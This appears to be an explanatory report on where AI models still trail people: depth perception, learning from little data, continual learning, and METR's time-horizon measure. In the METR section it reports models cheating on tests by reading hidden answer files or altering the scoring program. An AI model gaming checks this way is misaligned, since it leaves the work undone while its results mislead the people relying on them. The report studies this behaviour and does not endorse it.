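If models fail because they receive too little detail, letting them look more closely should help. Guo and colleagues tested this on 388 of the questions by running four models inside Claude Code and Codex, programs from Anthropic and OpenAI that let a model run software. The models could then crop and enlarge pictures or extract more frames from a video. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 54.4% to 59.3%.

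One question was about a 20-minute film in which a man walks up to a couple. Without tools, Astra answered that the man had noticed the woman looking at him through opera glasses. With tools, it found the relevant ten seconds, enlarged the frames and saw that she had dropped her handkerchief.

With tools, most types of perception error fell by about a fifth, and missed clues fell by 29%. Falling-T errors, in which a model mistakes an overlap in the picture for an alignment in space, fell only from 102 to 101. Enlarging a flat picture adds no information about depth. In one case, using tools led to a wrong answer. Without them, Claude Opus 5 had correctly answered on all three tries that a light bulb hung behind a bald man. With them, it measured pixel positions and drew a vertical line down the picture. It then considered and dismissed the idea that the bulb might hang behind him, and concluded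 that it would fall on his head.

Low resolution can't explain the depth errors, because people judged depth from the same flat pictures. They use clues such as shadows, relative size and where an object touches the ground. A robot needs this skill even more than a chatbot does, because it has to reach for what it sees.

### Architecture or training

These failures could come from the architecture, for example because the encoder compresses a picture before the model can look for the details needed to answer the question. They could also come from too little training on such questions, since text contains many worked sums but few explanations of why a bulb hangs behind someone's head.

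When five or more models failed a question, a median of 80% of them failed for the same reason. Similar encoders could explain this, but so could similar training data. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual tasks that people find easy, notes that failures on such tests reveal gaps but don't establish their causes.

The speed of improvement somewhat supports the training explanation. The table shows scores on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* for successive models in three product lines.

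| Product line | Older model | Newer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus | Opus 5: 30.5% | Opus 5.5: 44.6% |
| GPT Sol | GPT-6 Sol: 31.2% | GPT-6.1 Sol: 46.6% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 1.2: 24.5% | 1.3: 37.4% |

The models in each pair differ by 13 to 15 points, well outside the margins of error, and the two Opus models came out less than three months apart. Guo and colleagues conclude that "current scaling paradigms have so far yielded limited progress", but their experiments varied the compute and tools a model had while answering, not its training compute. Their results suggest that something in the development of new models is helping a lot. It may be more training data, a larger network or a better encoder, but the companies have not published enough to tell which.

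Researchers with access to a model's weights could tell these explanations apart. They could train a small classifier to judge, from the image tokens alone, which of two objects is nearer. If the classifier succeeded where the full model failed, the information would have survived the encoder, and the fault would lie in how the model uses it. If the classifier failed too, the researchers could train the same encoder on many depth questions and test it on unfamiliar kinds of scene. If it then succeeded, the architecture would have been adequate. If errors levelled off despite more training and fell only when each picture got more tokens, the architecture would be the limit.

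Even then, the obvious repair would be another neural network, perhaps one that learns from video how objects move.

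## Learning from little experience and learning on the job

If developers close the gap in visual judgement by training on more examples, they will probably need far more than people do. A four-year-old who speaks in full sentences has heard a tiny fraction of the number of words used to pretrain a language model. People also keep learning on the job, whereas a model's weights stay fixed after release. Fixed weights are the main reason GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories in the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues.

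### How many words a child hears

The psychologist Michael Frank estimated in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023) that a child hears at most about a million words a month. A child in a home with little conversation may hear a tenth of that. Reading two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year.

| Person | Words heard or read so far | Chinchilla's training text, as a multiple |
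| --- | --- | --- |
| Five-year-old, little conversation | 6 million | 170,000 |
| Five-year-old, upper estimate | 60 million | 17,000 |
| Twenty-year-old, little conversation or reading | 30 million | 33,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 2,500 |

DeepMind trained the language model Chinchilla on about a trillion tokens in 2022. The last column counts each token as a word, which overstates the ratios by about a third. Even so, a child who heard a million words a month would need about 83,000 years to hear a trillion.

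Frank notes that children at the low end of the range can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. He suggests that children may start with some knowledge, that they connect words to what they see and touch, and that adults talk with them and respond to them. He also thinks part of the gap comes from the tests, since researchers give children simple tasks with plenty of help and give models hard ones.

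Feng, Goodman and Frank found in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024) that speech to children was not uniquely valuable for training language models. They were testing whether better data might explain children's advantage over the models, since adults speak to small children in short sentences about things in view. They think it more likely that children's learning is much more efficient than current training methods.

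### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is an annual contest, first held in 2023, in which researchers train language models from scratch on roughly as many words as a child hears. The limit is 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. At Frank's upper rate, a child hears 100 million words in a little over eight years.

Entrants may choose their own text or use the organisers' collection. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes that collection as mainly transcribed speech to children (29 million words), children's stories (26 million), film subtitles (20 million) and articles from the Simple English Wikipedia (15 million). In the main track of the 2025 round, a model could be trained on at most a billion words, counting repeats, which allows ten passes over the full 100 million.

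The best-known test in the contest, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The toys in the box are wet" and "The toys in the box is wet". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the scores from several rounds.

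| System | Training text | Score on BLiMP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, a standard design | 100 million words | 75% |
| GPT-BERT, winner in 2024 | 10 million words | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million words | 86% |
| Individual people | | about 90% |
| Pooled judgement of twenty people | | 96% |

GPT-BERT trained on a tenth of the text did better than GPT-2 trained on all of it. A standard language model is trained only to predict the next word. GPT-BERT is also trained to fill in words hidden in the middle of a passage, so it learns to use the context on both sides.

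No contest entry beat GPT-BERT in the main track in 2025. GPT-BERT's best version scored 43.5 overall, compared with 36.6 for the leading new entry. New methods did better in the 10-million-word track. One winner, by Lukas Edman and Alexander Fraser, hides the words that are hardest for the model to predict, and it scored a point higher than GPT-BERT on the language tasks. Changes to the training task or the network helped most, while extra compute made no clear difference in either track. The most popular idea, ordering the text by difficulty as in a school curriculum, has not brought consistent gains.

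The 2026 round added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), a paper by one of the entrants, reports that the best score posted there by September was 80.75%, on English.

These scores make the small models look closer to children than they are. To turn "The girl who is sleeping can sing" into a question, a learner has to move the right verb to the front. Moving the first verb gives "Is the girl who sleeping can sing?" Children learn a rule that depends on the structure of the sentence and say "Can the girl who is sleeping sing?" Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on up to 50 million words, whatever the text, hardly beat guessing on tests of this kind. Children have heard about 50 million words by the age of five, when they handle syntax much as adults do.

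The small models also cannot pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing this ability and concluded that it does not develop reliably on so little text. They cite research in which the internal mechanism behind it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 40 times Frank's upper estimate for a five-year-old.

The contest is also easier than a child's task in two ways. A model may read the same text ten times, while a child hears most sentences once. The organisers justified repetition in earlier rounds by saying that people can learn again from their memories, but Bazin and colleagues object that nobody has shown that children learn syntax this way. GPT-BERT's text was also very different from what a child hears. Two thirds of it came from educational web pages and from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a much larger language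 model. GPT-BERT may therefore have gained some of the benefit of that model's enormous training through its own 100 million words.

The BabyLM contest shows that deep learning can use data far better than it does with standard training methods. The gains came from a few academic teams with little compute, and large companies have had less reason to look for them while more text was available. But nothing in the contest yet suggests that these gains together would match a child's efficiency.

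### LeCun's count of what a child sees

Children learn from far fewer words than language models do, but by Yann LeCun's estimate they take in about as much data when it is counted in bytes. In a February 2026 speech, reported by Hindustan Times in *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he said that all public text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly the visual information a child receives in four years.

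A child of four has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or eleven hours a day. LeCun puts the flow from the eyes to the brain at about 2 megabytes a second, because the two optic nerves have about two million fibres between them and he allows each one a byte a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes = 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

He concludes that training on text alone cannot produce human-level intelligence. For comparison, he notes that YouTube users upload the same amount of video in about 30 minutes.

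The child's total depends heavily on what one counts. In early 2024 LeCun used 20 megabytes a second, which made it ten times larger. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people act on only about 10 bits of information a second, however much reaches their senses. Over 16,000 hours that comes to 72 megabytes, less than a millionth of LeCun's figure. Visual input is also more repetitive than text, because a room looks almost the same from one second to the next.

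Children born blind are a harder problem for the argument, because they miss nearly all of these bytes and still learn to speak and reason well. The amount of visual data therefore cannot be what makes people intelligent, though it could still matter for judging distances or handling objects, where today's models are weak.

The estimate counts against models that learn only from text, not against deep learning in general. It also weakens the common criticism that deep learning needs far more data than people do. If a child's experience contains as much data as the internet's text, people may learn less efficiently than the word counts imply.

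### What evolution could have supplied

A common reply to the word counts is that a child doesn't start from nothing, because evolution did part of the training in advance by shaping the brain over hundreds of millions of years. Joshua Tenenbaum, who studies human and machine learning at MIT, makes a similar point in MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*. He said people are intelligent at simple things from the start, whereas AI can start "very dumb" and become very smart.

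The size of the genome limits what evolution can have passed on. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters, each with four possible values (two bits), so the genome holds about 775 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so the genome cannot specify the strength of each one, as a file of weights does for a neural network. It can specify the brain's layout, the rules by which connections change, what feels rewarding, and a few early habits such as looking at faces. These correspond more closely to a neural network's design and training program than to pretraining.

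Recently invented skills are another test of what evolution supplied. Writing is about 5,000 years old, and until the last few centuries most people never learned it, so evolution had little chance to prepare children for reading. They still learn to read in a few years, from far less text than a language model needs. The same holds for chess, programming and driving. Evolution must therefore have given people a general ability to learn quickly, in addition to any knowledge of particular things.

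An experiment at New York University tested whether a child's first words require built-in knowledge. Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues used video from a camera that a boy called Sam wore on his head, beginning when he was six months old. According to Scientific American, they trained a generic network on still frames from 61 hours of this footage, about 1% of Sam's waking hours over the period, along with transcripts of what people were saying. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So a network with no innate ideas about objects or people can learn some common nouns from a small part of one child's experience. The test covered only 22 words, though, and matching nouns to pictures is much easier than using them in conversation.

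If evolution did the equivalent of some pretraining, the fairest comparison may be between an adult and a pretrained model that both face a new task. Genewein and colleagues make a related distinction, arguing that an ideal learner should be compared with a training procedure, and a finished model only with an ideal learner that has seen the same data. Pretrained models often pick up new tasks quickly. Given a handful of examples in the prompt, they can sort messages into invented categories or follow an unfamiliar format. But they lose the skill when the session ends, while the adult still has it a month later.

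### Why new training erases old skills

A model could learn on the job by continuing to train on each new task, but neural networks trained this way tend to lose what they learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

A model with two weights can show how this happens. Suppose it quotes postage by using a base weight for every parcel and adding a surcharge weight for parcels going abroad. Developers first train it only on foreign parcels, which cost €20. Both weights start at zero and affect these quotes equally, so gradient descent raises them together until each is 10. The developers then train it only on domestic parcels, which cost €4. Those quotes use only the base weight, so it falls from 10 to 4 while the surcharge weight stays at 10. The model now quotes €14 for a foreign parcel instead of €20.

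The model could have priced every parcel correctly with a base of 4 and a surcharge of 16, and training on a mixture of domestic and foreign parcels would have found these values. Training on domestic parcels alone gave gradient descent no information about foreign ones. Large networks have the same problem because each weight contributes to many skills.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989. They trained a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. As it learned the new sums, it quickly stopped getting the old ones right.

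Forgetting is one reason companies release models with fixed weights, but there are others. A company tests a model for errors and dangerous behaviour before release, and the results would be a less reliable guide to a model that had changed since. Users could also deliberately teach a model bad behaviour. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release after people on Twitter led it to post racist messages. A shared model that learned from all its users might also repeat one customer's secrets to another.

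Giving each user a separate copy of the network would prevent this, but the copies would need a lot of storage. A network with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight, so copies for 100 million users would take up about 100 exabytes. A company could instead store a small set of added weights for each user, which needs much less storage but leaves less room for new skills.

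### Working around fixed weights

Developers have found several ways to let a model use past experience without changing its weights. Sorting expense claims is a useful test, since a good clerk gets better at it every month.

The simplest substitute is a long context. The software gives the model the whole history of the job again with each new claim. Several leading models accept about a million tokens, or 750,000 words. A clerk who reads and hears 20,000 words a day at work would pass that in less than eight weeks. Long contexts also take a lot of computation, because a standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so twice the text means about four times the comparisons. Within one session, though, the method can work very well. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning in context nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

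A model can keep what it learns between sessions by saving notes to a file, with entries such as "hotel breakfasts go under travel, not meals", and reading the file at the start of the next session. This works for rules that fit into a sentence, but it works badly for skills that people cannot fully describe, such as noticing that a receipt looks forged. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel made this objection in 2025 with a thought experiment about learning the saxophone. A student tries to play, makes mistakes and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student has to play well after only reading the notes. Patel argued that no amount of notes would produce a good player this way.

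With retrieval, software stores a large collection of documents and adds to the prompt the passages that best match the current question. Genewein and colleagues describe this as memory that is almost unlimited and easy to update. Retrieval is good at finding the one past claim that resembles today's. But a pattern that appears only across 5,000 claims, such as one department's invoices tending to arrive twice, may not be in any single passage. The model also has to search for the right thing.

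Retraining does change the weights. Every few months, companies train a new version on newer material mixed with the old, which is what the postage model needed. But the clerk's employer would have to wait for the next version and hand over private records. Even then, a few thousand expense claims would hardly affect a model that learns from trillions of words.

### Two methods that update the weights

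Researchers have also tried to make small, lasting changes to a model while it is in use. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT published SEAL, a method in which a language model writes its own training material. The model reads a passage and writes statements that follow from it. A short training run on these statements changes a small set of added weights. The model then answers questions about the passage without rereading it.

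The researchers used reinforcement learning to improve the first step, rewarding the model for statements that led to better answers after training. Their seven-billion-weight model answered 32.7% of the questions before any training on the passages. Training on the passages themselves raised this only to 33.5%. Training on the model's own statements raised it to 39.7%, and to 47.0% once reinforcement learning had improved the statements, slightly higher than with statements written by OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1.

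The result suggests that reading a text once teaches a network so little because the network needs the same fact in several forms. But SEAL doesn't prevent forgetting. The model's performance on earlier passages declined as it made more updates.

Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta tackled forgetting in October 2025. Their model has a memory layer with a large number of slots, and each token uses only a few of them. To teach the model a new fact, they train only the slots that this fact uses heavily and ordinary text uses rarely. In the postage example, this would mean giving domestic parcels their own weight. Setting that weight to −6 would lower their price to €4 without changing the €20 for foreign parcels.

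The researchers taught a small model 1,000 new facts in three ways and measured how well it still answered unrelated questions. Its score fell by 89% when they trained all the weights, by 71% when they trained a small set of added weights, and by 11% when they used the memory slots. The model learned the new facts about equally well with all three methods.

An 11% loss is still large for a product that has to learn every week. If each further thousand facts lowered the remaining score by 11%, only 31% of the original score would be left after ten rounds. The true loss might grow more slowly, since later facts could use slots that earlier ones had left alone. Both experiments also used small models and tested facts, which notes and retrieval already handle fairly well. Neither provides much evidence about the harder case of skills that improve with practice.

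### New method or more engineering

Researchers at the leading laboratories say their models lack the ability to learn after release. In June 2026, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind described "relatively broad consensus" that a model with frozen weights, built through pretraining and fine-tuning and given test-time compute and tools, is not enough for human-level AGI. They list continual learning, much longer contexts and working memory, and reliable decisions in interactive settings among the missing ingredients. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's work on its Gemini models, said in May 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. He added that they still cannot learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*.

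Researchers disagree about whether continual learning will require a new paradigm. Genewein and colleagues class it as an evolution of the current one, because a large community is already working on it with frontier models. They reserve "paradigm shift" for something like a completely new architecture or a new way of optimising networks. Khoja and Hiscott also expect a breakthrough within the current paradigm. LeCun calls large language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, and lists persistent memory among the things he wants from a new type of AI system.

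The disagreement is partly about what "continual learning" means. Genewein and colleagues note that some people already use the term for any system that saves useful notes and reads them later. By that standard, models have been learning continually for some time. People who mean lasting changes to the weights will say that no leading model does this for its users.

The best argument for the engineering view is that a model only has to keep its new skills until the next full retraining, which can mix them with everything else and restore what the model has forgotten. Small updates every night and a new version every few months might be enough. The parts of such a system already exist in some form, and companies with many customers have a strong incentive to put them together.

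This leaves out how little feedback people need. A supervisor tells the clerk once that client dinners need a second signature, and the clerk also starts checking client lunches. A model can turn a correction into many practice examples, as SEAL does, but for most office work nobody has an automatic way to score the practice. Reinforcement learning would need many scored attempts to learn what the clerk learned from one remark. Continual learning therefore faces the same problem as BabyLM, learning from little data, and solving forgetting would not solve it. Engineering will probably be enough for facts and explicit rules, but there is too little evidence so far to say whether it will be enough for skills.

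A direct test would be cheap by the industry's standards. Researchers could give two copies of a model and a new employee the same job for six months. Both copies would have notes and retrieval, and one would also have its weights updated. If the updated copy improved no faster than the other and the employee overtook both, more engineering of the present kind would look much less promising.

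## Finishing long jobs without help

Six months is far longer than any job in the usual tests of AI models. The best-known measure of how long a job they can finish alone is the time horizon from METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's internal data. It is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In under four years, the 50% horizon of the leading models has grown from minutes to roughly a working week. Two tests built from paid work give conflicting evidence of how useful that growth is. Models match professionals on most tasks in one, but in the other they still failed more than 95% of projects in early 2026.

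### From timed people to a fitted curve

METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check. It pays skilled people to attempt most of them as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the model. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. An ordinary average would be two hours and twenty minutes, because it gives the slowest person more weight.

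The model then attempts each task six times inside a harness. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the model's success against task length. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the fit uses the logarithm of the time humans take, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from four to eight.

Suppose a model attempts five tasks, with these results:

| Human time | Successes in six tries | Chance on the fitted curve |
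| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 5 | 82% |
| 1 hour | 4 | 68% |
| 2 hours | 3 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 32% |
| 8 hours | 1 | 18% |

The curve that fits best is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.77 × d))

where d is the number of doublings between two hours and the task's length, negative for shorter tasks. The 50% horizon is two hours, because the exponent is then zero. For 80%, e^(0.77 × d) has to equal one quarter, so d is −1.8 and the 80% horizon is about 35 minutes.

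The horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long the model runs. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every task of that length. When GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, METR looked at its results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

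### The series since GPT-4

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's first paper on the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. In March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

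| Model | Date | 50% horizon | March 2026 correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | Not included |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | Not included |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | Included |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours | Included |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About one working week | Later estimate, with new tasks |

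METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, and the correction lowered that by about a sixth. Changing the tasks can shift an estimate more, as with GPT-5, whose horizon was 137 minutes on the old task set and 214 minutes on the new one.

The figure for Astra is the least certain in the table. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's estimates on 20 November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks of about a working week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Going from GPT-5's 214 minutes to 40 hours in 13 months takes 3.5 doublings, or one every 3.7 months, so the two claims are at least consistent.

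### How much lower the 80% horizon is

Few employers would accept work that is wrong half the time. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter than its 50% horizon. The GPT-5 figures below come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that quotes METR's report on the model. The 80% figure for Mythos comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam.

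| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon if errors came at a constant rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 37 seconds | 68 seconds |
| GPT-5 (old tasks) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (before the correction) | 14.5 hours | 1 hour 3 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | About 4 hours | At least 5 hours |

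The last column uses a model from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which assumes that an agent has the same small chance of a fatal error in every minute of work a task would take a human. The agent's success rate then halves each time the task grows by a fixed length, its half-life, which is the same as its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is always 32% of that length, and the 99% horizon is about 1.4%. Under this model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours could do tasks of only about 35 minutes with 99% reliability.

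All four measured 80% horizons are shorter than the constant-rate model predicts. Weak areas, unlike random slips, would produce this pattern, because a model that cannot do certain kinds of task at all fails some short ones however reliable it is elsewhere. GPT-5's split into thirds fits this explanation, as does the way errors on elementary questions cluster in a few families of prompts. A user can find slips by running a task twice and comparing the answers, but this doesn't help with a task the model always gets wrong.

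Marcus objects that the 50% bar does not address reliable performance at all. METR does not report a 99% horizon because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. It expects higher reliability to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. If so, the 99% horizon would reach the current 50% horizon in less than two years at the recent pace, because the constant-rate model puts it about six doublings behind.

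### When a model passes nearly every task

Tests measure a horizon well only if they include tasks that the model usually fails. Suppose a better model attempts each of the five tasks in the worked example six times and succeeds 6, 6, 5, 5 and 4 times. The fitted 50% horizon is 12.5 hours, although the longest task takes eight. If the model succeeds once more on the eight-hour task, the horizon rises to 31 hours.

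Claude Opus 4.6 was already close to this point. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." For Mythos, METR gave only a lower bound and warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time.

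Cheating made the problem worse. A model cheats when it exploits a flaw in the test, for example by reading a hidden answer file or altering the program that scores it. METR searches for such runs with software and has several people review them. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the 50% horizon was about 11 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure robust. The lower one is more relevant to a company that wants to delegate work, because a faked result leaves the work undone, but it may understate what the model could have done on a test it could not cheat.

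The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to include people's failed attempts. A task that two people finished in three hours while four others gave up is harder than a three-hour average suggests. Including the failures raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models equally shifts the trend without changing its slope. The slope would also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

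A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people can make it much harder for a model or barely harder, depending on the starting length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that equal multiples of human time add equal difficulty. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 were almost equally difficult for the models. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Lee estimates GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes and o1's at 40, so most of that tenfold gain came in the range where longer tasks are barely harder. The growth since GPT-5 came above that range, which makes it harder to dismiss.

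### Whole freelance projects and separate professional tasks

METR's tasks provide little evidence about work outside software, or about work that only a person can judge. Two tests from autumn 2025 cover such work.

For *GDPval*, a test from OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to build tasks from their own work. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. A task might be to write a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and the average task takes an expert about seven hours. Other professionals from the same occupation compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of tasks on which they prefer the model's work or judge the two equally good.

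*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead tests models on 240 whole projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including architectural plans, animated videos, computer games and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer about 11.5 hours and the mean was about 29. The model receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product. Human graders compare the model's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the model's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

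| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit of work | One professional task | One freelance project |
| Typical human time | 7 hours (mean) | 11.5 hours (median) |
| Best first result | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus, an AI agent) |
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| Later score | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) | 4.2% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |

GPT-5 matched or beat professionals on nearly two fifths of the GDPval tasks but completed 4 of 240 freelance projects. The later scores are from models of the first half of 2026, so newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra may do much better. OpenAI built GDPval and published the result for GPT-5.5, its own model.

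Length explains little of the difference, since a typical freelance project is less than twice as long as a typical GDPval task. The kind of product matters more. Most GDPval tasks produce documents, spreadsheets or slides, while many of the freelance projects produce a video, a drawing or a three-dimensional model. To finish one of those, a model has to check its own work visually for errors, such as a door that opens into a wall, and models are still bad at this.

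In a GDPval task, someone has also already decided most of what to produce. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when given more context, and in many jobs, collecting that context is much of the work.

Projects also pass or fail as a whole, so errors compound across their parts as they do across the steps of any long task. Nearly half of the failures in the first round involved poor quality, and about a third involved incomplete work, such as a video much shorter than the client had ordered. The low automation rate means that models cannot yet do most of these projects without help, but they may still be useful, because a professional can often fix a draft with one missing part in minutes.

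The two scores may still reflect similar progress. On the curve in the worked example, each doubling of the horizon raises the success rate on a task by a larger or smaller amount, depending on where the rate starts:

| Doublings of the horizon | Starting from 33% | Starting from 2.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 52% | 5% |
| 2 | 70% | 11% |
| 3 | 83% | 21% |
| 4 | 91% | 36% |

Patwardhan and colleagues found that GDPval scores rose roughly linearly, as they should in the middle of the curve if the horizon grows exponentially. The Remote Labor Index would start at the bottom of the curve, where several doublings of the horizon add only a few points. If it followed the curve, its rate would pass 50% after about five doublings. It would not follow the curve if the failures came from a lack of something that longer horizons don't supply, such as good visual judgement.

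### Success rates on real work

Companies have begun to publish how often their own agents succeed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update on AI use inside the company, estimates that agents working alone completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks that would take four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

These figures give a rough estimate of the horizon on real work. A logistic curve through the two October points, each placed in the middle of its range, crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours, and the same method gives about 50 minutes for March. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, a little more slowly than METR's did.

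The 2.2-hour level is much lower than METR's, as Astra's reported working week is about 18 times as long. Part of the difference comes from whose working time is counted. METR describes its two-hour task as one that a new hire with little context could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project needs much less time, and Naam estimates that the new hire could take up to ten times as long.

The 80% horizon is a bigger problem for the optimistic view. The same two curves put it at about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, so it barely rose while the 50% horizon more than doubled. Each curve has only two points, both far from 80%, which is too little to establish this. But Naam, who used more of OpenAI's data and adjusted for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, also gets 16 minutes. He finds that the figure grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's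 chart implied. He puts Google's agents at nine minutes. Estimates based on METR's measure are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure.

The kind of task matters at least as much as its length. Working alone, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. These differences are one reason a single number for all work can mislead. A few kinds of task with low success rates can also keep the 80% figure low for a long time.

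### How far the doublings will carry

Kwa and colleagues wrote that if their results generalised to real software work, AI systems would within five years automate many tasks that take people a month. Newer figures imply this would happen sooner. If the 50% horizon doubled every 3.6 months from 40 hours in September 2026, it would reach a working month of 167 hours in spring 2027 and a working year of 2,000 hours in spring 2028.

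This trend is the best evidence that the gap between machines and people is closing under the same methods. It has lasted since 2019, through the changes in training that came with reasoning models. Kwa and colleagues attribute it mainly to better reliability, recovery from mistakes, logical reasoning and use of tools, all of which long jobs need. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth, though from very different starting levels.

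Steady growth also makes large measurement errors less important. If METR's figures are 18 times too high for real work, AI would reach today's figures on real work after about four doublings, or 15 months. Naam makes the same point about a hundredfold gap, which is only seven doublings, but he argues that the gap is growing every month rather than staying constant.

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* gives reasons why the gap between agents' test results and their performance in real work might grow. The tasks in METR's original set are scored automatically, involve no other people or agents, and rarely limit resources or punish mistakes. An agent can usually recover from deleting the wrong file in a test, but it can't take back an email to the wrong customer. Longer jobs give agents more chances to make mistakes they can't undo. Agents also did substantially worse when METR scored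 their work as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

In the November update, METR tested judgement directly by asking models to design new evaluations of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful and that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning probably explains part of this pattern, because it needs scored attempts, and computers can score millions of coding tasks but almost none that involve choosing a good research question.

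These objections weaken the forecast, some more than others. Noise at the edge of the test set makes the figure for each new model unreliable, but it has little effect on a trend over seven years. The objection to the 50% bar is serious if OpenAI's 80% horizon really has stalled, which should be clear after a few more months of data. The limits of checkable tasks are the strongest reason to doubt that a machine with a one-year horizon in 2028 could do a person's job for a year.

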